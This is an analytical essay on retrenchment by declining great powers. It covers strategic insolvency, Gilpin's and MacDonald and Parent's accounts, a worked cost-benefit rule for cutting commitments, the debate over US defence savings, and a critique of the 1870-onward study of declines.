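# Retrenchment by Declining Great Powers: Does Cutting Commitments Restore Security?

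## Strategic insolvency and the choices of a declining power

The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent define retrenchment as "an intentional reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy". Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, calls their treatment of the subject arguably the most thorough so far. Scholars mostly use the term for great powers, the few states strong enough to shape events well beyond their borders, and usually for those in decline. Such a state has promised to defend allies, sea lanes, colonies or frontiers, and those promises have become harder to pay for since it made them. Scholars and governments have long disagreed about whether cutting back makes the state safer or only reveals its weakness.

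### Commitments and means

The idea of strategic insolvency draws on Walter Lippmann, an American newspaper columnist who wrote in 1943 that foreign policy consists in balancing a nation's commitments against its power, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". This formula became the standard for American realists, according to *Shielding the Republic* in the Claremont Review of Books. A commitment here is an obligation or goal that a state has taken on and must use its means to uphold. Those means are its available money, forces, people, allies and time. A state is strategically insolvent when its commitments require more than its means can cover.

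In *Coping with the Lippmann Gap* (1987), the political scientist Samuel Huntington drew attention to the domestic side of Lippmann's scheme, in which a solvent foreign policy commands support at home and an insolvent one causes deep political dissension. Lippmann's example was the early United States, which he thought insolvent from 1789 to 1823 and solvent afterwards, once it had limited its commitments to the western hemisphere and had the British fleet behind them. Few historians today would defend his reading of the later period, and it exaggerated American dependence on British sea power, as *IR Folks from Times Past* (2014) points out. The example still shows that a state can be solvent by relying on another state's power.

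"Insolvency" is a business term that fits states imperfectly. A firm that lives beyond its means goes bankrupt, but a state that does so may also face "lethal reprisals", as MacDonald and Parent write in a passage from *Twilight of the Titans* quoted in The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019). A firm's debts also fall due on known dates, whereas most strategic commitments resemble insurance policies. A guarantee of an ally's border may require little until somebody crosses it. A state can therefore go for years with more commitments than it could honour, and its government may not know how large the shortfall is until a challenge comes. Two challenges may come at once, which is one reason to want Lippmann's surplus.

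### How a growing state falls behind

Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of power compared with other great powers, and it can happen to a state that gets richer every year. Suppose a country has an economy of 100 and its rivals together have 300, so its share is 25 percent. If it grows at 2 percent a year and they grow at 5, after twenty years its economy is about 149 and theirs about 796, and its share is just under 16 percent. Suppose also that the country has promised to spend a third as much on its navy as its rivals spend on theirs, and that they spend 3 percent of their output throughout. Keeping the promise takes 3 percent of the country's output at the start and 5.4 percent after twenty years. That share of output nearly doubles even though the country has promised nothing new and its economy has grown by half.

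Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, gives the standard account of why this happens. Military and industrial techniques spread from the leading state to others and erode its advantage. At home, consumption and the costs of protection rise while growth slows. Meanwhile, a rising state finds it easier to change the existing order, including its spheres of influence and above all its distribution of territory. The declining state's commitments therefore cost more to maintain, partly because a rival is now strong enough to contest them. Gilpin's main example is Britain in the last decades of the nineteenth century, when the economy still looked strong but industrial expansion, innovation and domestic investment had all slowed, while France, Germany, the United States, Japan and Russia were expanding.

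To count cases of decline, scholars need a more precise test than "slipping". In their Belfer Center policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent define acute relative decline as a great power's loss of a rank in its share of great-power GDP that lasts five years or more. Researchers can apply this test consistently to any country with usable economic figures. The historian Philip Zelikow objects that it leaves out beliefs. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), he argues that leaders respond to decline as they perceive it, and that they have often perceived it when GDP rankings did not change.

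### Defeat, isolationism and appeasement

Retrenchment differs from defeat because it is intentional. A state that loses a province in a war also has fewer commitments afterwards, but its enemy chose which ones it gave up. Gilpin thought that if a power refuses to retrench and then has to do so under threat or after losing a war, it loses more prestige and its allies go over to the winner.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Strategy of Retrenchment and Its Consequences* (2015) describes retrenchment as a move towards lower costs and fewer commitments that need not end in having none. Retrenchment therefore differs from isolationism, in which a country avoids strategic commitments altogether. A government that closes half its foreign bases but keeps every alliance is still retrenching.

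Appeasement, which means making concessions to a rising power in the hope of satisfying its ambitions, is harder to distinguish from retrenchment. Gilpin treats it as the most difficult method of retrenchment, while *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (MacDonald and Parent, 2021) lists it as a separate strategy. Separating the two seems better, because either can fail without the other. Retrenchment works if the state spends less and is no less safe, whereas appeasement works only if the rival is content with what it gets. A single act can still serve both purposes. In the 1890s Britain settled the border between Venezuela and British Guiana as the Americans wished and in effect accepted American primacy in the Caribbean, which satisfied a rising power and freed Britain to concentrate elsewhere.

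### The menu

Gilpin reduces a declining power's options to finding more resources or lowering its costs, and says that governments prefer the first. MacDonald and Parent's handbook chapter gives a partly overlapping list of five grand strategies: expansion, bluffing, binding, retrenchment and appeasement.

A declining power that tries to raise more resources usually starts with taxes at home or tribute from abroad, and people resist both. The French monarchy's attempt to fund its contest with Britain through taxes helped to set off the Revolution, and Athens's allies revolted when it demanded more tribute. Governments then turn to inflation or to manipulating the terms of trade, which also bring hardship in the long run. Gilpin considers it most satisfactory to get more out of existing resources, as imperial China did for centuries by staying ahead of its neighbours in military, economic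 and organisational skill. He thinks this seldom happens, because reform threatens established privileges and a society in decline tends to be too pessimistic to attempt it.

A state that already has too much to defend may still expand, because a frontier further out may cost less to defend than the present one. Gilpin, following Edward Luttwak's study of Roman strategy, partly explains Rome's later conquests this way. But each new frontier needs defending too, and a state with a habit of expanding finds it hard to stop.

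A state can also rely on partners. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which let it turn to the German naval challenge. Gilpin sees several dangers in this approach. The larger ally tends to overpay, as he thought the United States did in NATO, and the smaller one may drag it into disputes of its own. Partners also grow stronger and may change sides. The Goths, for example, learned Roman military techniques while helping to guard the empire's frontiers, and then used them against Rome. In a related strategy, usually called binding, a power that expects to weaken ties others into rules and institutions while it still has the influence to write them.

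Bluffing leaves every commitment in place and relies on nobody testing them. It requires no new taxes or awkward conversations with allies, which must be much of its appeal. The Belfer Center brief predicts that more disciplined adversaries will exploit states that pretend to be stronger than they are. That is plausible, but the record may be biased against bluffing, because historians notice the bluffs that rivals called and can mistake a bluff that held until the state recovered for ordinary resolve.

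A declining state may also choose preventive war, attacking a rising state while it still has the advantage. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that a destructive war on good terms now may look better than peace on bad terms later. Preemptive war is different because it is motivated by the advantage of striking first. Gilpin's classic case of preventive war is Sparta's attack on Athens. He claims that statesmen who saw a choice between declining and fighting have mostly fought, which is hard to reconcile with MacDonald and Parent's study of declines since 1870. He also warns that those who start such wars soon lose control of them.

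Cutting commitments can simply mean leaving places that cost too much to hold. Gilpin suggests that the Byzantine Empire lasted a thousand years partly because it gave up exposed western provinces and consolidated in the east. Governments rarely rely on only one strategy. Before 1914, Britain made concessions, found partners and cut distant commitments, and could do several of these in a single treaty.

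### Retrenchment at home and abroad

MacDonald and Parent divide retrenchment into domestic and international forms. In domestic retrenchment, the state reduces military spending, reorganises its forces, reforms outdated institutions and moves the savings into more productive investment. In international retrenchment, it defuses possible flashpoints, rearranges its forces around the world and shifts burdens to allies.

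Cutting forces, giving up guarantees and reorganising the military affect the balance between commitments and means in different ways. A state that shrinks its army while keeping all its guarantees has fewer means to meet the same commitments, so its insolvency gets worse at first. The policy works only if the state spends the savings on something that makes it stronger later, and if nobody attacks in the meantime. Giving up a guarantee reduces the state's commitments, and can close part of the gap as soon as the forces behind it are free. Reorganisation can help without any fall in total spending, by moving forces to where they are most needed. Admiral Sir John Fisher argued for this when he said "We cannot have everything or be strong everywhere", a line The Federalist quotes from MacDonald and Parent's book.

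International retrenchment still covers a wide range of actions, from sending home one brigade to leaving a continent, so Graefrath classifies it by the kind and degree of disengagement. A state may reduce only its military presence, or its economic and diplomatic involvement as well, and the disengagement may be partial or complete.

| | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Military presence only** | *Cutting back:* the United States reduced its troops in Japan and South Korea from the 1970s while pledging more aid. | *Delegating:* the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 and kept control through the local government. |
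| **Military, economic and diplomatic involvement** | *Downsizing:* after the Cold War the United States cut its forces in Europe by about two-thirds and encouraged greater European autonomy. | *Abandoning:* Britain left India after the Second World War, and its last troops departed in 1948. |

All four types include some military withdrawal, so a state that ends an aid programme but keeps its garrison does not count, although it would under MacDonald and Parent's broader definition. A declining power may delegate to a state it still directs, as the Soviet Union did with Romania, or to a successor, a friendly state that is able and willing to take over the commitment. It then has to trust the successor to make its own decisions. Graefrath cites the political scientist Kyle Haynes's point that declining powers hesitate to leave a region they value until they can find such a successor.

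The labels are open to dispute. Graefrath treats American policy in Europe after 1989 as a model case of downsizing, but Zelikow remarks that few people think of it as retrenchment, since Washington kept the alliance together and gave it a new political purpose while cutting forces. Anyone measuring how often retrenchment succeeds must first decide whether to include such cases.

### Two predictions

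In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) argue that cutting commitments restores security. They argue that a state that spends less on secondary places has more for important ones or for its own economy, that it has fewer quarrels to be drawn into, and that its allies take on more of the work. They contrast this with the conventional belief that retrenchment "demoralizes allies and encourages external predation". Predation occurs when a rival exploits a state's weakness to take territory, allies or influence from it, or to weaken it further.

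Gilpin argues that cutting commitments signals waning power. Allies who see their protector weaken seek the best terms they can get from the rising state, and rivals "close in". He says the First World War began this way, with Russia and Austria in conflict over what the retreating Ottoman Empire had left behind. President Biden used the same reasoning in July 2022 when he said that the United States would not walk away from the Middle East and leave a vacuum for China, Russia or Iran. Graefrath replies that rivals get an opening when a great power loses authority, which is control based on both the ability to coerce and local acceptance. Most withdrawals, Graefrath argues, do not remove that authority.

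The two sides disagree even about how common retrenchment is. Gilpin says that declining powers seldom choose it, while MacDonald and Parent find that they often do. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since MacDonald and Parent count quiet budget cuts as retrenchment and Gilpin was writing about giving up commitments.

Whether a cut helps depends on how much it saves after subtracting any new costs it creates. If a withdrawal frees 10 billion dollars a year but emboldens a rival, and the state must then spend 12 billion defending something else, the state is further from solvency than before. But keeping the commitment also uses resources, so the cut should be judged against what would probably have happened to the commitment without it. Gilpin called retrenchment a hazardous course but thought a forced retreat later would be worse.

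## What a cut saves, and when raising means is better

A government that gives up a commitment seldom saves everything it was spending on it. Some costs continue under another budget heading, and the cut creates a few new ones. The net saving can therefore be much smaller than the sum in the budget.

### The accounting of a cut

Withdrawing troops from abroad first saves the costs of stationing them there, such as transport, local supplies, extra pay for overseas service and the upkeep of bases. The government keeps paying for their regular pay, training and equipment unless it disbands the units. For the United States, bringing troops home may save less than expected, because host governments generally cover many of the infrastructure costs of American forces and bases. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth (2012/13), in *Don't Come Home, America*, a defence of American commitments abroad, conclude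 that the savings would be modest if a force of similar size stayed in service at home.

They add that a lost base can be expensive to replace, because a state that leaves a region but wants the option to fight there may have to buy costly long-range ships and aircraft. It also can't always close the base and reopen it later, since bases in places like the Middle East need a large permanent staff to stay usable, according to Brooks's interview with Admiral William Fallon.

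Allies may want compensation for a cut, such as the extra aid Washington pledged to Japan and South Korea. If a rival then gains ground, the state may also have to spend more on defending something else. How often rivals gain ground after a cut is a separate and much disputed question, but an estimate of the savings needs to include this possible expense.

Savings also tend to arrive late. *How the U.S. Military Can Save $1 Trillion* (Friedman 2016), a plan published by the libertarian Cato Institute, phases in cuts over ten years to ease the adjustment at home and abroad, so 70 percent of the savings come in the second five years. On that schedule, a state that is insolvent today would receive only 30 percent of the savings in the first five years.

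### A worked example

In an invented example, a state has means of 100 and four commitments that cost 40, 35, 30 and 25. The total cost is 130, so the gap between cost and means is 30.

The state drops the third commitment, which costs 30, disbands the forces behind it and pays the abandoned ally 5 in aid. Its net saving is 25 and the gap falls to 5. If a rival then moves into the space and makes the second commitment harder to defend, at an extra cost of 8, the net saving falls to 17 and the gap rises to 13. If the state had kept the forces and brought them home, it might have saved only 18 of the 30. After the 5 in aid, the gap would be 17 before any rival moved.

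| | Cost that stops | Aid to the ally | Cost of the rival's gain | Net saving | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forces disbanded, no rival gains** | 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| **Forces disbanded, a rival gains** | 30 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| **Forces kept, no rival gains** | 18 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| **Forces kept, a rival gains** | 18 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 |

With these numbers, keeping the forces costs more (12) than the rival's gain does (8). In the last row, the state has abandoned an ally and closed only a sixth of its gap. That row is somewhat pessimistic, though, because the returning forces may be able to do the extra work on the second commitment. If they can do all of it, the rival's gain adds no cost and the gap stays at 17. If they are the wrong kind of forces, such as mountain infantry when the state needs ships, the gap is 25.

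### When to cut and when to pay

A small net saving can still justify a cut if keeping the commitment and raising the same amount of means elsewhere would be worse. Let V be the value the state loses by giving up the commitment, S the net saving, and c the burden of raising one more unit of means, with V and c measured on the same scale. Keeping the commitment requires the state to raise S more units, a burden of S × c. So it should cut when V is less than S × c, or equivalently when c is greater than V divided by S.

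Suppose the third commitment is worth 15. With a net saving of 17, cutting is better than raising means when a unit of means costs more than about 0.88. If the state disbands the forces and no rival gains, the threshold drops to 0.60. If it keeps the forces and a rival gains, the threshold is 3, and cutting makes sense only for a state that finds it very hard to raise money. If the net saving is zero or less, the cut does not narrow the gap, and the state would need another reason to make it.

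V should be the value of trying to keep the commitment, which is small if the state would probably lose the place anyway in a few years. A government can also bluff and leave the gap open. The expected loss from bluffing sets a ceiling on c, since no government should give up more to close a gap than it expects to lose by leaving it open.

The cost of means usually rises as a state raises more, because it uses the cheapest sources first. Suppose that a state has a gap of 30 to close, and that the first unit costs 0.05, the second 0.10, and so on up to 1.50 for the thirtieth. A cut with a net saving of 17 spares the state the last 17 units, which cost 1.10 each on average, or 18.7 in all. That is more than the 15 the commitment is worth, so the state should make the cut and raise the remaining 13 units. The average cost of all 30 units is only 0.78, which is below the threshold of 0.88, so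 a government that compares cutting with the average cost of its taxes or loans will keep too many commitments.

Past spending should not count in the calculation. Charles Miller, in a chapter of *Strategic Retrenchment and Renewal in the American Experience* (Feaver, 2014), a US Army War College volume, warns against the sunk cost fallacy, in which people stay with a failing course to justify what they have already spent. He suggests asking whether the project would still be worth its future costs if the country had arrived at its present position for free. Past decisions can still affect future benefits, which belong in V. Earlier spending may have brought success close, for example, or partners may hesitate to join a country known for walking away. A leader who made the commitment may still refuse to drop it for personal reasons, because voters punish leaders who start something and back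 down. In that case, Miller suggests, it may be time for a new leader.

Nobody can measure V precisely, and two ministers who agree on every budget figure may still disagree about what an ally is worth. With the rule, they can work out how large that disagreement must be to change the decision. If the threshold is 0.60 and borrowing costs 2, the ally would have to be worth more than three times what they assumed to justify keeping it.

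### The price of more means

Governments can borrow, raise taxes or take money from other programmes, and Miller describes the drawbacks of each. Borrowing more normally raises interest rates. Interest payments then take up money that could have gone to defence, research or schools, and private firms have to compete with the government for capital. A state that can borrow cheaply has an advantage. According to studies he cites, low borrowing costs helped Britain outlast France in the eighteenth century and the United States outlast the Soviet Union. Higher taxes can discourage work and encourage evasion, but few economists believe that the United States is near the point where higher tax rates would bring in less revenue. Its top rates were far higher in the 1950s, when the economy grew faster. Cutting spending on education or research may reduce growth later, while cutting pensions or health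 care has less obvious effects on national power.

If military spending slowed economic growth, every unit raised now would reduce the means available later, and c would be much higher than it looks. The evidence that it does so is weak. Brooks and colleagues cite a review that concluded economists had not found military spending to be a significant determinant of growth. Miller describes a literature split about equally between studies that find a positive effect, a negative one and none. He rightly warns against taking too much comfort from this, because most governments have believed that overspending on defence would hurt their economies and have tried to avoid it, so the data contain few cases of overspending. Brooks and colleagues accept that decades of spending at Soviet levels, 20 to 25 percent of GDP, would be a burden. At the 3 to 5 percent that the United States was spending, slower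 growth probably adds little to c.

If reform worked, it would save money without the country giving up allies or anything else of value. Expert panels cited by Brooks and colleagues found possible savings of $30 billion to $50 billion a year, or $300 billion to $500 billion over ten years, from changes to how the Pentagon buys equipment and pays its people. Miller is sceptical about easy savings, since governments have had every reason to find them already. He notes that the United States had by then made wide use of contractors and was turning more to reservists. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, also argues that a narrower strategy would save substantially more than hunting for waste.

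Allies can also supply means, if they have them. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that America's allies spend too little because they expect the United States to cover the difference, which implies that the allies would spend more if the United States spent less. Miller accepts the logic but points out that the allies may also be short of money, or too weak even when they try. For example, the United States first hoped that Britain could do the fighting against Germany with American supplies, but Britain was not strong enough.

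Miller argues that states retrench to free their leaders' time and attention as well as money. A state can borrow to pay for another division, but it is hard to buy more of a president's time. A government whose leaders are overwhelmed may therefore have good reason to drop a commitment that costs very little money.

Miller thinks the choice depends on the threat a state faces and on its finances. When the threat over the short to medium term is high, he thinks a state should renew its efforts even if its finances are weak, because debt is better than national extinction. When the threat is low, a state with weak finances should retrench, and one with strong finances can do either. This is close to the rule above, with the threat standing in for V and the finances for c. Britain in 1940 was so short of money that it asked the exiled Belgian government for a loan to keep buying American supplies.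 It was right to raise more means on almost any terms, because the commitment at stake was its own survival.

Miller judged that the United States in 2012 faced a low threat and had weak finances, and he recommended retrenchment. He based much of his case on military spending in 2011, when the United States accounted for 41 percent of the world total and China for about 8 percent. He considered China the only plausible future rival and thought any challenge from it was some way off. Someone who thinks that challenge has since arrived should value American commitments in Asia more highly, and could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

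### Commitments that depend on each other

So far the rule has treated each commitment as if the others would stay the same, but often they do not. Suppose a state has two island bases that each cost 10 to garrison, and one supply fleet that serves both and costs 8. Closing one base saves 10, while closing both saves 28. If each base is worth 11 and a unit of means costs 1, a government that considers the bases separately will keep both, because 11 is more than 10. If it considers them together, it will close both, because their combined worth of 22 is less than the 28 saved.

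Links can also make a cut more expensive. If one base guards the sea route to another, closing it can make the second harder to supply or less valuable. The extra 8 in the earlier example was a cost of this kind. A government should therefore compare whole sets of commitments rather than cut the ones that look least valuable individually. Four commitments give only 16 possible sets, but twenty give more than a million, so in practice the government has to look for the few links that matter most.

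Reputation could link commitments that share no base or fleet. If rivals treat one withdrawal as a sign that the state will not fight elsewhere, every commitment it keeps becomes more expensive to defend. Scholars disagree about whether rivals reason this way. Miller reports Daryl Press's finding that leaders mostly take a state's behaviour on one issue as evidence about that issue alone, and Anne Sartori's argument that reputation matters most when issues are moderately connected. If Press is right, the government can ignore this added expense when it estimates what a cut would save.

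### How much American commitments cost

Scholars have argued most about actual sums in the case of the United States. Brooks and colleagues define the budgetary cost of its commitments as the difference between what the present strategy requires and what its replacement would. They say there is no agreed estimate of either. They cite Friedman and Logan (2012), two Cato Institute analysts, who estimate that a complete withdrawal would save about $900 billion over ten years. To save that much, the country would have to end all its alliances, bring every soldier home, discharge many of them, shrink the nuclear force and buy far fewer weapons.

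Brooks and colleagues call that a significant saving, but point out that few supporters of retrenchment want to go that far. Most want to keep some allies, or to defend them from a distance, and such plans might save little or nothing if the country still needs forces that can cross an ocean and fight. They also thought the existing strategy was getting cheaper. The Pentagon was already planning for cuts of just under $500 billion, and said these would not compromise its strategy. Brooks and colleagues expected defence spending to fall from 4.5 percent of GDP in 2012 to less than 3 percent by 2017. *Why America Should Not Retrench*, a Belfer Center policy brief of their article, says the country could keep its commitments for far less than it had normally spent since 2001.

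The critics' figures are larger. The Cato Institute's *Budgetary Savings from Military Restraint* (2010) proposed cuts of more than $1.2 trillion over ten years. The Army and Marine Corps would shrink by about a third, the Navy would lose four carrier battle groups and the Air Force six fighter wing equivalents. Retrenchment itself would save less than $1.2 trillion, perhaps much less, because the total includes savings on administration, pay and benefits, as well as deep cuts to nuclear weapons and missile defence that the paper says would make sense under the existing strategy too.

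Friedman's 2016 plan would have cut defence spending over a decade from the planned $6.3 trillion to $5.2 trillion, or by about 17 percent. He considered this cautious, partly because his team prepared the plan for a budgeting exercise that allowed cuts to only three-quarters of the defence budget. The other four think tanks in the exercise all chose to increase military spending. Brookings' *American Military Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2013) suggested a smaller cut, with a net saving of perhaps $100 billion to $150 billion, to contribute to ten-year deficit reduction of around $2.5 trillion.

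These estimates are hard to compare because they start from different baselines. Friedman and Logan noted that the automatic cuts due to begin in 2013 would take about $500 billion from the Pentagon over nine years without changing any alliance. A withdrawal made after cuts like that saves less. The estimates also date from 2010 to 2016, so they don't show what the same withdrawals would save from the American budget of 2025 or 2026, when forces, prices and rivals are different.

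Adding up the costs of individual regions can also overstate savings, because the same forces may serve more than one region. Barry Posen's *Pull Back* (Foreign Affairs, 2013) says that protecting the flow of oil from the Persian Gulf takes at least 15 percent of the US defence budget. On a budget of $530 billion a year, about what Brookings proposed, that would be some $80 billion a year, or $800 billion over ten years. This is nearly as much as Friedman and Logan expected to save by leaving everywhere. Part of the difference may be that carriers and aircraft bought for the Gulf can also serve in Asia, like the supply fleet that served two islands. The United States would save the full 15 percent only if it got rid of those carriers and aircraft.

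The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than their totals suggest. Brooks and colleagues accept that a country would save a lot by ending its commitments and disbanding the forces behind them, but they doubt that their opponents would do this. The two camps debated the issue in letters published as *Debating American Engagement* (Craig, Friedman and colleagues, 2013). In *How To Think About The Future Of American Foreign Policy*, Beauchamp (2013) quotes the reply by Brooks and colleagues, who point out that Friedman and his co-authors also favour "a U.S. military with global reach far exceeding any rival". This is a fair point, although a military can shrink by a sixth and still far exceed any rival. Beauchamp concludes that the argument is much more about bases and alliances than about the size of the military.

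### What the commitments pay back

An expensive commitment may be worth keeping if its benefits are large enough. Brooks and colleagues argue that American protection gives Washington influence over its allies' economic policies. Their best recent example is the trade agreement with South Korea that took effect in 2012. Former officials told Ikenberry that Seoul wanted the deal largely to strengthen the alliance, and that Seoul made concessions when the Americans reopened the terms on cars, labour and the environment. Brooks and colleagues also argue that America's military position helps the dollar remain the world's reserve currency, which lets the country borrow on better terms. Historians working from declassified documents have shown that Washington used its troops and guarantees as direct leverage over allies' economic policies during the Cold War.

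The Cold War documents are stronger evidence than the interviews, because officials who managed the alliances are likely to think well of them. The sums Brooks and colleagues give also look small. They cite estimates that the Korean agreement would add $10 billion to $25 billion to American GDP over ten years. If the government takes a fifth of that in taxes, its revenue grows by $2 billion to $5 billion, while Friedman and Logan's saving is $90 billion a year. This comparison isn't fair, because the gain from one agreement with one ally should be compared with the cost of protecting that ally alone, and some version of the deal might have happened anyway. The dollar's role is probably worth far more, but Brooks and colleagues don't estimate how much of it the country would lose by retrenching.

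Critics think that the commitments reduce American influence as well as costing money. Posen calls the policy "self-abrading" because each attempt at control creates new resistance. Others complain that protected allies spend too little on their own defence. Brooks and colleagues reply that no major power has built up its forces or formed an alliance to balance the United States since the Cold War, a claim that was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now. They also argue that the United States can bargain with allies for something in return for protection, because it can refuse to protect any country it likes. The War on the Rocks article treats the budget savings as secondary to the strategic benefits of doing less. Someone with that view thinks V is close to zero or even negative, and would cut the commitments at almost any net saving.

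The costs of war are harder to assign. If having bases and forces around the world makes a country more likely to fight, then some of the cost of its wars belongs to its commitments. Brooks and colleagues admit that global reach increases the opportunities to use force, but say that the case against it rests mostly on Iraq, which accounted for 64 percent of the budget cost of all American wars since 1990. They thought the country had learned from Iraq to avoid such wars, as it had for a time after Vietnam. But even if such wars are rare, their expected cost can be large. If a set of commitments raises the chance of a $1 trillion war in a given decade by ten percentage points, it adds $100 billion to that decade's expected costs, as much as the lower end of the net saving that Brookings proposed.

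## MacDonald and Parent's study of declines since 1870

MacDonald and Parent tried to settle how declining powers fare by counting cases. Their 2011 article, *Graceful Decline?*, compares 18 declines since 1870. Their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, revises the data and adds six long case studies. They conclude that most declining powers retrench, that declining powers get into fewer disputes than other powers, and that only states that retrench regain their old position. The claim about recovery is by far the weakest, because it compares 15 states that retrenched with three that did not.

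### How they chose the cases

MacDonald and Parent started in 1870 because reliable output figures for the great powers begin then. They studied every acute relative decline since that year, counting one whenever a great power fell in the GDP rankings for at least five years. They set the five-year minimum to exclude brief slumps.

The book covers nine powers: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia (later the Soviet Union), Japan, the United States and China. Ma Xiangbo (2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* ("How declining great powers retrench"), says the list comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of states and conflicts, and the output figures from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates.

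Because the study counts lost ranks, it can miss a large decline and include a small one. If the leading power has half of the group's output and the runner-up has a fifth, the leader could fall to 35 percent, remain first, and not count as a case. Two evenly matched countries can change places after a small difference in growth. Zelikow points out that by this test neither the United States nor China has ever declined.

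MacDonald and Parent then judged whether each declining state had retrenched. Their article defines retrenchment as lowering the cost of foreign policy by moving resources from peripheral commitments to core ones, a definition Onea (2016) quotes in *Immoderate greatness*. Eleven of the 18 states clearly met this definition, and four more could be classified either way. The study counted a state as recovered if it regained its former rank. This is an economic test, so a state could pass it without being any safer.

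### What declining powers did

Sixty-one percent of the declining powers retrenched, or 83 percent if the doubtful cases are included. Either figure is hard to reconcile with Gilpin's view that declining powers seldom retrench. Democracies were about as likely to retrench as other states. The Belfer Center brief also compares declining powers with other great powers over five-year periods.

| Over five years | Comparison group | Declining powers |
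|---|---|---|
| **Military personnel** | up 2.1% (powers not in decline) | down 0.8% |
| **Military spending** | up 8.4% (powers not in decline) | up 2.2% |
| **New alliance agreements** | 1.75 (average great power) | 3.6 (large declines only) |

The declining powers in MacDonald and Parent's study increased their military budgets by an average of 2.2 percent over five years, although MacDonald and Parent describe them as cutting those budgets. Other great powers increased theirs by an average of 8.4 percent. This difference need not reflect a decision to do less. A declining state's economy usually grows more slowly than its rivals', so its military budget will too if the government keeps spending the same share of output.

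The personnel figures are better evidence because they show an actual fall, though a small one. An army of 500,000 would lose 4,000 soldiers. Both averages include states that did not retrench, so they probably understate how much the typical retrenching state pulled back.

The alliance figures are harder to interpret because an alliance is also a new commitment. A new ally may take over some of a state's military duties, as Japan did for Britain after 1902, but a state that signs three or four agreements in five years could end up with more commitments than before.

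The study's most useful results on security concern militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute and 25 percent less likely to be in one at all. They were also much less likely to let a dispute escalate to a high level. Their lower rate of involvement suggests that rivals did not regularly attack declining states, since the targets of attacks count as participants and such attacks should have put declining states in more disputes than other powers. However, the data omit cases in which a rival got what it wanted without making a threat, so a declining power that always gave way would look very peaceful.

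War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four of the 18 cases, or 6 to 22 percent. It is hard to say whether 22 percent is low without knowing how often great powers went to war over similar periods when no ranks were changing.

### Speed of decline

The speed of a state's decline best predicted how much it retrenched and in what ways. States that fell faster were more likely to give up risky commitments, rely on other states, cut military spending and avoid starting or escalating disputes.

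This is a stronger test than the simple count because a well-known theory predicts the opposite. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state in deep decline expects to be attacked once it is weaker, so it has the best reason to start a war while it can still win. If he is right, the steepest declines should produce the most aggressive policies.

MacDonald and Parent, in *Twilight of the Titans*, reply that preventive war is a poor choice however deep the decline. They argue that a shallow decline is not dangerous enough to justify a great power war, while a deep one usually comes from social and economic weaknesses that winning would not repair. Victory can also leave the winner with hostile populations to govern and frightened neutrals to deal with. Sparta, for example, lost to Thebes not long after defeating Athens.

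MacDonald and Parent also think that rising powers have good reason to wait. Rapid growth causes domestic strains that a major war would worsen, and a premature bid for dominance can unite other states against the challenger. The declining power still has a large economy, an experienced military and old allies, and its rival may slow down or take on expensive commitments of its own. They are not persuaded by Gilpin's fear that concessions destroy prestige, because they think prestige has always depended on the power behind it. "Commitments are checks," they write, and a state with less power to back its commitments should make fewer of them.

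A second group of theories predicts that interest groups, bureaucracies and governing coalitions that benefit from existing commitments will block any cut. MacDonald and Parent accept that this happens, but argue that decline gives leaders a reason to push reforms through, and that few states are so captured by domestic interests that they can ignore the pressure. Democracies and other regimes behaved similarly, which fits this argument, although the comparison shows little about how long each government delayed.

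### What changed in the book

The book covers 16 cases, compared with 18 in the article, and focuses on the depth of decline. Depth is the fall in a state's share of great-power GDP during the five years after it lost its rank. According to Ma, a fall of less than 2 percentage points is shallow, 2 to 4 is moderate, and more than 4 is deep. In the earlier example of relative decline, the country's share would fall from 25 percent to about 22.4 percent in the first five years, so it would count as a moderate case if it had lost a rank at the start.

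MacDonald and Parent expect a state in shallow decline to make changes mainly at home, where it does not need anyone else's agreement, and to cut commitments abroad as well if the decline deepens. They list four conditions that can speed up or slow this process. Leading states tend to be slower because their leaders are used to thinking of them as strong and may try to hide the decline. A state will cut more readily if its allies can take over some of its work, if it can leave one region without weakening its position in others, and if it has little fear of invasion.

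To test this, they compared the 16 cases on military spending, personnel, new alliances, the number of disputes a state joined, the number it started, and how hostile the disputes became. The results broadly fitted the theory. The exceptions were Britain in 1946, which was also one of the article's two case studies, and the Soviet Union in 1987. Both were highly belligerent while in decline, though neither launched a preventive war. A government can evidently cut some commitments and fight hard over others.

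The book pairs its six case studies by depth of decline. Britain's declines in 1872 and 1908 were shallow, those of Russia in 1888 and France in 1893 were moderate, and those of Russia in 1903 and France in 1925 were deep. Because each country appears twice, MacDonald and Parent can compare its behavior under different circumstances while its geography stays the same. In Britain, for example, the two main parties understood the decline in much the same way and followed similar policies, which counts against the theory of domestic paralysis.

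Russia and France, the two states in deep decline, retrenched by less than the theory predicts, and both later suffered major failures. Russia would not carry through lasting reform at home, and France could not build alliances strong enough to deal with a recovering Germany. MacDonald and Parent say that retrenchment worked for Russia, but that the reforms did not go far enough or last long enough. This may be right, but states in deep decline need to retrench most, and if they usually cannot retrench enough, advising them to do more is of limited use.

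The book also reports that other states do not generally see declining states as easy targets, and that declining states tend to win the conflicts they choose to start. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a cautious state picks fights it expects to win.

### Did retrenchment lead to recovery?

In the 2011 data, six of the fifteen retrenching states (40 percent) regained their old rank. None of the three states that did not retrench did so. In their book, MacDonald and Parent make the strong claim that a declining state is more likely than not to fail to recover, but can recover only by retrenching.

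None of the three states that did not retrench recovered, but this could be due to chance. If retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the 18 states, the probability that all three would miss out is 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16, or about 0.27. This calculation is not from MacDonald and Parent.

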